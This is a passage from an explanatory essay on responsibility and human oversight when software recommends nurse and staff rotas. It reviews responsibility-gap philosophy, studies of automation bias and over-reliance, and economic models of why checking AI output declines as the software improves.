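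Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. The argument for assistance-only tools relies on the same link between responsibility and final authority. Elish objects that designers have moved much of the control over a flight into software, while the rule still assigns responsibility to the pilot.

Applying these cases to staff rotas takes care because they were emergencies that lasted minutes or hours, whereas a planner often has weeks. Elish also writes about how the American press and public assign blame, not about legal liability. Lawyers have a similar worry, though. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) counts rules that make the wrong party liable as a gap in the law, and warns that they may put liability on the nearest human operator.

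The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s are a counterexample, because the blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. In six known accidents, this radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses after its display had shown technicians an error, as if no dose had reached the patient. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already found the fault in the software. People seem to blame the nearest person most readily when they learn of the harm before anyone has looked into the causes. They normally learn of problems with rotas this way. A nurse sees the new schedule on her phone and goes to the ward manager, who may know no more about it than she does.

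*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes what such conversations are like for the person who has to do the explaining. The researchers interviewed 16 workers in the United States, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a mixed group they call management. Each had used a workplace system for at least three months. The interviews took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

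The clinicians received suggestions and made the final decision themselves, but the finance workers had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could offer little more than an apology. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had failed to take these circumstances into account, and they had little means of giving it that feedback. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where people remain accountable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to the system.

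None of the finance workers scheduled anyone, and they lacked even the final say that a planner formally has. The study also can't separate the effect of the system's role from the effect of the industry, because almost all the examples of each role came from one kind of work. Three of the 16 people used scheduling software (two crew members at a chain and a supply chain analyst), but none appears to have approved rotas. The most relevant comment for planners comes from a recruiting director, whose team treated the software's recommendation as the starting point. People had to explain themselves to the team only if they disagreed with the recommendation.

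Lee and colleagues mention another 2026 study, by Özdemir and colleagues, that is closer to the planner's job. The study found that frontline supervisors take on accountability for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. In *The hollowing of the manager*, Enstroem (2026) uses the term "bounded agency" for a related condition in which software and official procedures limit what managers can decide, but the paper is theoretical and includes no measurements.

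*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of warehouse workers' experiences, however, disagrees with theorists who expect managers under such systems to lose all power to decide. It found that managers looked into the context behind the tracking data and stepped in, so human and algorithmic control were mixed. Having the final say therefore sometimes comes with control and sometimes doesn't, and we can't determine which from the label "assistance-only".

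### What a planner can't see

A planner who reads the schedule a program recommends knows who will work on Saturday, which is enough to catch some mistakes. But the planner may not know why the program chose that schedule, which alternatives it rejected, or how close their scores were. Knowing what else was possible usually helps a planner recognize a bad recommendation.

Philosophers have mostly discussed a harder form of ignorance. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the debate to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we trace the error to the people who designed or controlled it, because they determined how it would behave. Matthias argued that this fails for machines that learn from experience, since nobody specifically programmed what they do. We must then either use such machines and accept that they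 will sometimes do things for which no one is responsible, or give them up and lose their benefits. Using them creates a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions of being responsible, though it seems that someone should.

Matthias's argument applies to some parts of scheduling software much better than to others. A machine-learning forecast can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, for instance by predicting a quiet Saturday because its data don't include a festival in the next street. But the part that chooses between Schedule A and Schedule B in the earlier example adds up penalties, using numbers that somebody typed in. If the planner doesn't know that a refused wish adds 1 point and a missing nurse adds 10, it is because nobody has told them, and head office could easily show both figures on the screen.

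If nobody could have known a fact, there may be a responsibility gap. But if the employer knew it and withheld it from the planner, someone in head office meets the knowledge condition.

Even when a forecasting system learns, someone chose to rely on it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) describes a view on which designers and users are responsible precisely because they deployed a system they neither understood nor controlled. This seems right about whoever bought the software and decided how far to trust it, but it is harsh on a ward manager who came to work and found it already installed.

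### Many hands

Control and knowledge may exist in an organisation but be divided among many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. According to Elish, she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. The Therac-25 was one of her examples, because many programmers and executives had contributed to it.

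A small rota can have the same problem. Suppose a night shift needs 5.5 nurses, but the program schedules five because the supplier's default setting rounds down. Head office has decided not to pay for a spare nurse to cover sickness. The planner thinks the result is tight but approves it. On the night, one nurse is ill, so only four work the shift.

Five people would have turned up if the supplier had rounded up, head office had paid for a spare, or the planner had added someone. Each of the three can truthfully say that either of the others could have prevented the shortage, but that doesn't excuse any of them. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so more for head office doesn't mean less for the planner. Three people who each could and should have prevented a harm can each be fully responsible for not doing so. Involving several people does create a practical difficulty,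 because a nurse who worked that night doesn't know whom to ask, and each person she asks can send her to another.

Organisations normally deal with this by dividing decisions into jobs and giving each job to someone. Software can upset that division. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* (Valentine, Pratt and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening at a large online clothes retailer, called AlgoCo in the paper, where the work was planning stock rather than staff. One researcher spent ten months there as an unpaid programme manager, following a team before, during and after a new algorithm was introduced, and returned a year later for another month.

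AlgoCo had divided its buying much as other retailers do. In the researchers' illustration, five teams each get 100,000 of a quarter's 500,000 items, and each of the five buyers on a team gets 20,000 items and a set of targets. A buyer could answer for the men's denim because she had chosen it. Data scientists then built a tool that recommended which styles to stock, and how many of each, to maximize a measure such as the share of items that customers kept. It took seconds to do calculations that used to take weeks. Buyers still set the constraints and made the final selection, so the tool was decision support in the ordinary sense.

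Problems arose when the company tried running the tool for several buyers at once. The combined plans had better predicted results than the sum of the separate plans, because the algorithm could trade one buyer's items against another's and find styles that fell between two buyers' jobs. The data scientists proposed planning for a whole team and dropping individual buyers' targets, and one manager agreed to try it. Executives and data scientists recognised that this would change who was accountable for decisions. When the researcher returned a year later, the company had made some progress but had not reorganised the department.

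The better results were only forecasts, and an ethnography of one company can't show that an algorithm would have the same effect elsewhere. Conditions at AlgoCo also favoured the tool, because the buyers had high status and had helped to design it. But staff scheduling has some of the features that caused the tension. A hospital divides its nurses among wards partly to give each ward manager a manageable number of people to schedule, and an optimiser could find savings by ignoring the boundaries between wards.

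If the AI moves a nurse from ward 1, where her absence adds 10 points to the total penalty, to ward 2, where her presence removes 15, the hospital's total falls by 5. The manager of ward 1 sees only a shift that is one nurse short and has to justify it to the people working that night, even though the reason lies on another ward. Each ward manager may still have an "approve" button, but weighing the trade-off between wards is nobody's job unless the hospital assigns it to someone, such as a manager who oversees both.

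### Control at a distance, and whether there is a gap

Some philosophers still require human control but don't think it has to come from the last person in the chain. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many states wanted humans to keep control over the use of force but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from the observation that being present, or "in the loop", isn't enough. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on has too little information and too few options to be in control.

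They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person along the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road* (2022), a study of physicians' attitudes, quotes a fuller version of the tracing condition, in which that person must also have a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

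*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that engineers usually assess control by the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking depends instead on whether the machine's behaviour would change if the reasons changed. A scheduling program that gives every refused wish the same 1-point penalty treats a concert and a funeral alike, so it fails to track a difference that any decent manager would act on. If the planner can mark the funeral as essential and the rota changes, the software and planner together do track it. The same applies to private information that the planner knows but no system records.

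The argument for assistance-only tools overlooks that tracing could lead to someone other than the planner, such as an analyst in head office who set the weights and understood what they would do to people. The schedule would then meet the tracing condition even though the planner understood very little. The theory supports the claim that some human should be responsible, but not that it has to be the planner.

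The weak point of the tracking condition is that it leaves open whose reasons count. A program that cuts every idle hour may track head office's reasons perfectly and the nurses' hardly at all. *Many roads lead to Rome* points out that applying the condition means establishing which values a system should follow. Most of the dispute over a rota is about those values. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that meaningful human control remains vague and contested in law, and that a human overseer may be ineffective when a system works far faster than people can.

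Different kinds of responsibility can be missing. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) summarises a classification of four such gaps by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, which builds on older work by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A culpability gap exists if nobody fairly deserves blame or legal liability. A moral accountability gap exists if people can't understand and explain what a system did. A public accountability gap is a version of this for public bodies, whose decisions citizens are entitled to question. The fourth gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, which people may neglect if they don't realise it is theirs.

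The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Showing the planner the weights would help close an accountability gap, since the planner could then explain the rota. But it wouldn't ensure that anyone checks whether the same people always get the worst shifts, so an employer has to give that task to somebody.

Others doubt that there is a gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists several of them, including Daniel Tigard, who argues that no gap remains once we are clear about what responsibility means. Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to say more exactly when they occur and why we should worry about them. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) divides such sceptics into those who think no responsibility needs assigning and those who think our usual methods already assign it to the right people.

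For scheduling, the sceptics seem mostly right about blame. Identifiable people chose the weights and set the budget, and it is hard to think of an unfair rota for which nobody met the conditions for responsibility, except perhaps after a freak forecasting error. But knowing that a responsible person exists somewhere doesn't help a nurse much. She may not be able to reach anyone who can explain her rota, which is a problem whether or not philosophers would call it a responsibility gap.

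Danaher argues instead that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option leaves someone with a fair complaint, and making them is a burden. Choosing which of two nurses with small children works on Christmas Day is a modest example, and many managers would happily leave it to a program. The alternative, which Danaher calls responsibilisation, is to face the choice and accept responsibility for it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends this idea to doctors who must act on advice they can't check. An employer could do the same by announcing in advance that it will answer for whatever its scheduling software recommends. That seems better than a gap that suits managers, because the nurse who works on Christmas Day can dispute the decision with someone responsible for it.

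### Who answers for Schedule A?

The planner who approved Schedule A filled every shift but refused three of one nurse's requests. Head office had set the weights, and the planner saw only the highest-scoring schedule. The planner helped cause the result, had the job of approving a rota, and now has to answer to the nurse.

Whether the planner is also to blame depends on what was wrong with Schedule A. Choosing A over B is defensible, since B left a shift one nurse short and patients might have suffered. A better complaint is that the planner could have used Schedule C, which spread the three refusals over three nurses. A and C had the same score, so one nurse had three wishes refused because of how a program broke the tie.

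If the tool showed only a grid of shifts, the planner had no sign of C and little reason to look for it. The supplier had written a penalty that only adds up refusals, and head office had accepted it. If the tool listed refused wishes, the same name appeared three times, and a planner with twenty minutes to spare should have tried a swap. A planner who had already asked head office for a fairer rule, without success, did what the job required, and the blame shifts to head office. The table assigns the remaining responsibility on the same principle, that people are responsible for what they could have known and changed.

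| What went wrong | Who answers for it first | What the planner still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| A refused wish counts for too little | Head office, which set the weight | Passing on complaints about the results |
| Refusals pile up on one person | The supplier, or head office if it could change the formula | Noticing the repeated name, if the tool shows it |
| The ward has nobody to cover sickness | Head office, which set the budget | Warning head office before the rota goes out |
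| The program lacks a fact that the planner knows | The planner, if the tool allows changes | Acting on the fact, or reporting that the tool won't allow it |
| The program breaks a rule that the supplier said it would keep | The supplier | Reading any warning |

The supplier's share of the responsibility depends heavily on what it told its customer. If it explained in the manual that a simple total can give one person every refusal, and the program offers a formula that prevents this, head office made the choice. If the supplier didn't mention the problem, knowing that customers rarely change the default, it bears much of the responsibility, even if it sells the product as decision support.

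This division should matter little to the nurse. Her employer chose the supplier and appointed the planner, so it owes her an answer about the whole rota. The employer can have the planner give her that answer, but it must first tell the planner what the answer is.

Some faults don't show up in any single schedule. If the same nurse loses three wishes in January, February and March, a program that starts each month from zero will score every month as acceptable, and a planner who reads one rota at a time may well miss the pattern too. A crew member in Lee and colleagues' study wondered why one colleague was always on the bar. Explaining a single day's assignment wouldn't have answered that, because someone would have had to look through months of records. If only head office has those records, head office is responsible for checking them.

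## How advice changes the planner's judgement

To notice a repeated name or an overstretched night shift, a planner has to review the rota with some independence from the program that proposed it. Seeing the program's answer first makes this harder. Researchers have studied this effect since the 1990s, mostly in pilots, doctors and recruiters and rarely in shift planners, so much of the evidence comes from work that only partly resembles scheduling.

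One effect of advice is anchoring, the pull of the first number or proposal a person sees. A ward manager who would have rostered seven nurses may settle on six after reading a recommendation of five. Another effect is automation bias. *Automation bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for errors people make when they let automated cues replace their own search for information. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a planner sees an empty list of rule breaches and overlooks a new starter alone on nights. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation although better evidence was available, as when a planner gives a nurse a sixth day in a row because the program suggested it.

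Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that the planner's own check would have shown to be wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that a check would have shown to be right. Neither term specifies the cause. A planner may over-rely because of anchoring, a lack of time, or a regional manager who dislikes overrides. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines causes in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user.

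### What an experiment has to measure

To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without advice, what the software advised, what the person finally decided, and which answer was right. The informative cases are those in which only the person or only the software was right.

| Planner's own judgement | Software's advice | If the planner follows the advice | If the planner ignores it |
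|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Good judgement |
| Wrong | Right | Good reliance | Under-reliance |

A planner's acceptance rate does not show whether they can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 suggestions are right. A planner who accepts exactly those 80 has judged every suggestion correctly. A planner who accepts 80 at random has the same 80 per cent acceptance rate, but on average accepts 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones.

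Researchers can find out what people would have decided alone by asking them before they see the advice, or by giving a comparison group no advice. In scheduling, it is harder to establish the right answer. Whether a rota breaks a rest rule is a matter of fact, but people disagree about what is fair, and a staffing level the planner rejected is never tried. One solution is to plant errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this with AI-generated diagrams in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, putting errors into 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the outputs that 577 people worked with. In scheduling, researchers could suggest a change that leaves an intensive-care shift without a trained nurse and count how many planners accept it.

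Planners rarely get such clear feedback. Cohen et al. (2026), in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, describe a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor may learn whether the AI was right only if someone takes a biopsy. Doctors and planners can therefore keep trusting a poor system or reject a good one.

### A test with hospital staff

The most direct evidence on scheduling comes from Rollwagen and colleagues, who tested their nurse-scheduling prototype on 12 ward managers or assistant ward managers and four nurses. Each person judged six suggested shift changes on a screen that gave a short reason for each, and six on a screen that gave none. The researchers varied the order of the two screens, used eye-tracking glasses to record where people looked, and asked them to think aloud.

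The explanations hardly affected what people did. On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. They rated their confidence in their decisions almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale. Yet most people who engaged with the explanations called them useful, and five said they made them more willing to act on the advice. Planners whose employer asked whether explanations helped would probably say yes, even if their decisions had hardly changed.

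The explanations did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that people used the explanations as a substitute for checking the schedule. They compare this with experiments on "placebic" explanations, which reassure people whatever they contain.

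That reading is plausible, but the eye-tracking data also allow a more favourable one. Extra text takes time to read, and people didn't look for longer overall, so the share of time they spent on everything else had to fall. The average viewing times for the advice, the list of rule breaches and the schedule add up to about 162 seconds on both screens, or 27 seconds per suggestion. The average time on the schedule fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers don't regard this drop as reliable with so few people. An experienced planner who read "reduction of overstaffing" may also have known which part of the schedule to check, and so needed less time. The study didn't measure how many bad suggestions people caught, so we can't tell whether they checked less well or just faster.

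Cohen et al. report theoretical work consistent with both readings. In those models, poor explanations save people mental effort without making them more accurate, whereas good ones can reduce over-reliance but sometimes take more effort to use. "Reduction of overstaffing" seems closer to a poor explanation, because it gives a benefit of the change but omits the drawbacks for the nurse.

Rollwagen and colleagues also tested ways of presenting the prototype's forecasts of care and absences. One version showed the forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was more uncertain. When asked which day was the most uncertain, many people pointed to the day on which the band was highest instead of widest, even with a note on the screen explaining how to read it. Average confidence fell from 5.00 without the band to 3.94 with it.

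People were still about equally good at finding the days that needed action, so the uncertainty band mostly lowered their confidence. This isn't necessarily bad, because a bare line hides the uncertainty in a forecast, and a planner who has seen it ought to be less sure. But people can't adjust sensibly to a warning that they misread. Several also didn't know what to do with the information, though one planner would roster a spare person on days when the forecast of absences was especially uncertain.

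Sixteen people at one hospital are too few to rule out a modest effect of explanations on acceptance. The researchers tested their own prototype on partly invented data. They had adapted a real rota, given the nurses fictitious names and drawn the uncertainty bands by hand. The fictitious names matter a good deal because a planner has no private information about people who don't exist. On a real ward, a manager might immediately decline a suggestion because two of the nurses don't get on.

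The study also can't show whether accepting about three-quarters of the suggestions was too much or too little, because nobody scored the suggestions as right or wrong. It had no condition without advice, so it can't show how far the advice moved planners from the rotas they would have made themselves. Planners who felt more confident accepted fewer suggestions, so some may have been weighing the advice against their own view, but this is weak evidence because the study had only 16 people and no score for correctness.

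### Seeing the advice first

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, had 122 people choose between job applicants in five rounds. One group saw a software ranking of the applicants before reading about them, a second saw it afterwards, and a third had no ranking.

Langer and colleagues expected each order to have advantages. People who see a ranking first can save time, but they may give serious attention only to the top names. People who study the applicants first have a view of their own to compare with the ranking, but they save no time and may need more. In the experiment, those who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew faster over the five rounds than in the other groups. Their satisfaction and confidence don't show that they chose better, and in the hospital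 study confidence was a poor guide to performance.

Planners can't realistically make their own decision before seeing the software's suggestion when they are planning a whole month's rota. Managers in the Taiwanese hospital needed 32 hours to make one by hand, so doing that first would lose all the time the software was meant to save. Deciding first makes more sense for small decisions, such as who should cover for a sick colleague. A planner can think of a name in a few seconds before opening the ranked list, and will then notice if the software ranks someone else first.

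### Too much reliance and too little

Some of the clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from an experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit, which the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a 1990s report for NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

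Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted them. Overall, however, they responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.7 against 83.7. Scheduling software could likewise prevent more mistakes than it causes while introducing a new kind of error that an employer could reduce. To see both effects, the employer would have to track total mistakes as well as the bad suggestions its planners accepted.

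The students underestimated the aid. They thought about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when 94 per cent were. They followed it even though they believed that almost one instruction in five was wrong. The joystick also kept them busy, much as a ringing phone and a queue at the office door keep a ward manager busy. Telling planners that the software makes mistakes may therefore do little to stop them following its advice, particularly when they are busy.

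Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and give advice too little weight. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others in which several hundred radiologists examined scans with or without an AI tool. The tool alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but on average those who had it did no better than those who didn't. They shifted towards its predictions less than they should have, and they forgot that it often used the same information as they did. Agreement between a person and a tool is weaker evidence if both rely on the same scan. A store manager who remembers that last December was busy could make this mistake by taking a high forecast as confirmation, when the program also based it on that month's sales.

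The broadest summary is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

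Both comparisons in the meta-analysis matter to an employer. If a ward's rotas improve after it buys software, planners with software have done better than planners alone, but the planner's review may not have improved the software's draft. Scheduling might be a field where review does improve the draft, since planners have information the program lacks. That depends on what happens when planners override the program, which the next section examines.

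### When a check isn't worth the planner's time

A planner with a good tool may stop checking its entries not only out of psychological habit but also because checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose it takes three minutes to check an entry properly, by looking at the nurse's recent shifts, her requests and who else is working. An error that nobody catches later takes the planner 60 minutes of phone calls to repair. If *p* is the share of entries that are wrong, checking one avoids 60*p* minutes of repairs on average. Checking therefore saves time overall only when 60*p* is greater than 3, which means that more than 5 per cent of entries are wrong.

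This sum leaves out the employee's loss. A nurse who gets a wrong shift may have to pay a babysitter or miss a family occasion, and that is equally bad for her whether the software gets one entry in ten wrong or one in a thousand. Suppose her loss is equivalent to four hours. The planner and the nurse then lose 300 minutes between them to each error, and a check is worthwhile whenever more than 1 per cent of entries are wrong. Between 1 and 5 per cent, checking is worthwhile overall but not for the planner, who has to do it. Below 1 per cent, it isn't worthwhile even when the nurse's loss is counted, but she still needs a way to get a wrong shift corrected.

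Employers or courts can shift some of the employee's loss onto those who could have prevented it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how the law might divide such losses between a manufacturer, which chooses how accurate its AI is, and a user, who chooses how much effort to make. For a planner who bears none of the loss and gets no credit for preventing it, the threshold stays at 5 per cent.

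A more accurate program can lead to a worse rota. Suppose a month's schedule has 500 entries and a check catches nine errors in ten, which raises the planner's threshold for checking to an error rate of about 5.6 per cent. When the program gets 6 per cent of entries wrong, the planner checks everything, finds 27 of the 30 errors and publishes a rota with three. The supplier then cuts the error rate to 4 per cent. This is below the threshold, so the planner stops checking and the nurses receive a rota with all 20 errors.

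At three minutes each, checking 500 entries would take the planner in this example 25 hours, so leaving some unchecked isn't laziness. At the same rate, checking the 585 or so entries in an average roster at the Taiwanese hospital would take 29 hours, nearly as long as making the roster by hand used to take. If an employer claims that its software has saved most of the planning time and that a manager carefully checks every entry, one of those claims is probably wrong.

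*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) gives a more general economic model of this problem, in which a worker chooses how much effort to make based on how reliable the AI is. When the AI is unreliable, more help from it can lower output, because the worker's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. In one simple version of the model, effort jumps at a reliability of (β − γ)/β, where β is the benefit of effort and γ is its cost. If β is 60 and γ is 3, this threshold is 95 per cent, the same as in the checking example. A real planner's attention probably fades more gradually, but the model suggests that a small improvement in the software could have a large effect on checking.

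Planners rarely know the true error rate, so their beliefs about it also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort as the AI improves. In the checking example, a planner who thinks 3 per cent of entries are wrong will stop checking, even if the true figure is 8 per cent and checking would still save time.

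Some experimental evidence, again from recruitment, supports the general pattern. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. This is stronger evidence than a model, but recruiters hired for an experiment don't have to work with the people they choose, whereas a ward manager will meet the nurses affected by a bad schedule.

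However, weighing effort against benefit doesn't fully explain when people check advice. Skitka's students believed the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time and could have checked it with a glance, so checking should have been worthwhile, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Busy people don't work out the value of each check, so an employer that wants its planners to check may have to make checking both worthwhile and hard to forget.

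### What it costs to keep people checking

An employer can try to make checking worthwhile for planners by rewarding good rotas or penalising errors. The table shows why this gets harder as the software improves. It still assumes that a check takes three minutes, and that it catches any error.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Checks needed to find one error | Time spent per error found |
|---|---|---|
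| 10% | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |

The planner gains from checking only if finding an error is worth more to them than the time in the last column. At an error rate of 5 per cent, avoiding the trouble of repairing the rota is just enough to justify checking. At 0.1 per cent, the planner would need a reward worth more than a week's work for each error found.

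Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025), of the Wharton business school, call this *The human-AI contracting paradox*. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they show that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then rationally give up on combining people and AI, even where that would produce the best results. It can instead delay using the AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the last option in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a firm that wants effort from its staff may invest less in making its AI reliable.

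Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In their model the AI gets a task wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort *e*, which costs the worker *c*(*e*), and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it, so it is right with probability

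1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

The employer can't see effort, so it pays for results. Suppose it pays *R* for every right answer. A little more effort raises the chance of catching an error by *q*′(*e*), but this matters only in the fraction *p* of tasks that the AI got wrong. It therefore brings the worker *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) in expected pay, and costs *c*′(*e*). The worker stops where the two are equal, which means that a given level of effort requires

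*R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*)).

Halving the AI's error rate doubles the payment needed for the same effort. Most of the money goes on answers the AI would have got right anyway, because the worker earns *R* for those too.

Yin and colleagues also prove that more elaborate schemes have the same problem. Under any payment rule that depends only on whether answers were right, including random spot checks and comparisons with colleagues' answers, the minimum payment rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, though it may rise more slowly than under a simple bonus. They propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying people for catching them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails. Whether this would suit a ward is a question about the design of the planner's job.

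The proof assumes that workers know the error rate and care only about pay and effort, which is true of few ward managers. If a manager gives the nurse's four hours half as much weight as the manager's own time, an error counts as 180 minutes, and the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile falls from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. A manager who cares about the staff will therefore keep checking for longer as the software improves, but will still stop once errors become rare enough.

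The result also depends on errors being spread evenly, so that a worker cannot tell where to look. According to Wharton, Bastani and Cachon find that people can check with less effort if they can tell when the AI is likely to fail. A scheduling program may be reliable on ordinary weeks and poor on public holidays. If 1 per cent of 500 entries are wrong, the planner needs 25 hours to check them all and find the five errors. If four of those errors are among the 40 holiday entries, the planner can find those four in two hours, which is well worth doing when each error caught saves 60 minutes.

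### Does accountability help?

Employers often hope that planners will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Early research partly supports this. As evidence that accountability can improve performance, Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found less automation bias among people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both requirements concern the outcome, whereas a planner who has to account for publishing the rota by noon has a different incentive.

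The results for professional pilots were less clear. In a flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt answerable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Adding "responsible for the rota" to a job description may therefore not produce the same care.

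Accountability can also make over-reliance worse, depending on what superiors blame people for. Cohen et al. report 2024 experiments by Nikpayam, Kremer and de Véricourt in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting AI advice, even when rejecting it had been correct. Anyone who expects to be blamed this way has a reason to accept advice they think is wrong.

Unequal blame can lead a planner to accept a recommendation they think is probably wrong. Suppose a planner gets three times as much blame for wrongly rejecting a recommendation as for wrongly accepting one. If *x* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, rejecting it is safer for the planner only when *x* is more than three times 1 − *x*, which means the planner must be more than 75 per cent sure that the software is wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A planner who is 70 per cent sure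 and says nothing is over-relying on the software, but training in statistics won't fix this, because the planner has judged the evidence correctly.

Some employers already treat accepting a recommendation differently from rejecting it. In one recruiting team, only those who disagreed with the software had to explain themselves. An employer that reviews only rejected recommendations makes accepting them safer for the planner, even if its sole aim was to learn from disagreements.

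### Losing the skill to check

A planner who seldom makes a rota may also get worse at judging one. Someone who has built many rotas by hand knows that two part-time nurses can cover a Sunday, and that a rota with no slack in the second week of January will fail. A manager who started the job after the software arrived may never have learned this, and will find it harder to spot faults in a tidy-looking draft.

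Some evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the tool before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may account for part of the fall.

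The size of this effect tells us little about planners, because spotting a growth on a screen takes quick perception, while making a rota is slower and relies more on knowing people. Forecasting is a closer comparison. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* summarises a 2025 model by Lu and Tomlin, in which giving managers a machine's demand forecast may reduce the effort they put into their own. Managers who forecast less also get less practice, though the model doesn't measure skill.

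*The Institutional Window* (2026) models the loss itself, building on a result by Singh and others. People lose skill on cases they leave to the AI and regain it on cases they work through themselves, but they learn mainly from those in which the AI fails. If *φ* is how fast they learn from a failure, *γ* is how fast their skill fades and *π* is how often the AI fails, the share of cases they must work on to stay as good as they were is

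*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

Suppose that people learn 20 times as fast from a failure as they forget. If the AI fails in 5 per cent of cases, they have to work on half of all cases to keep their skill. If it fails in 1 per cent, the share rises to 83 per cent. More reliable software therefore requires more practice, even though practice seems less necessary. For radiology, the paper concludes that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the machine, which would cancel most of the time saved.

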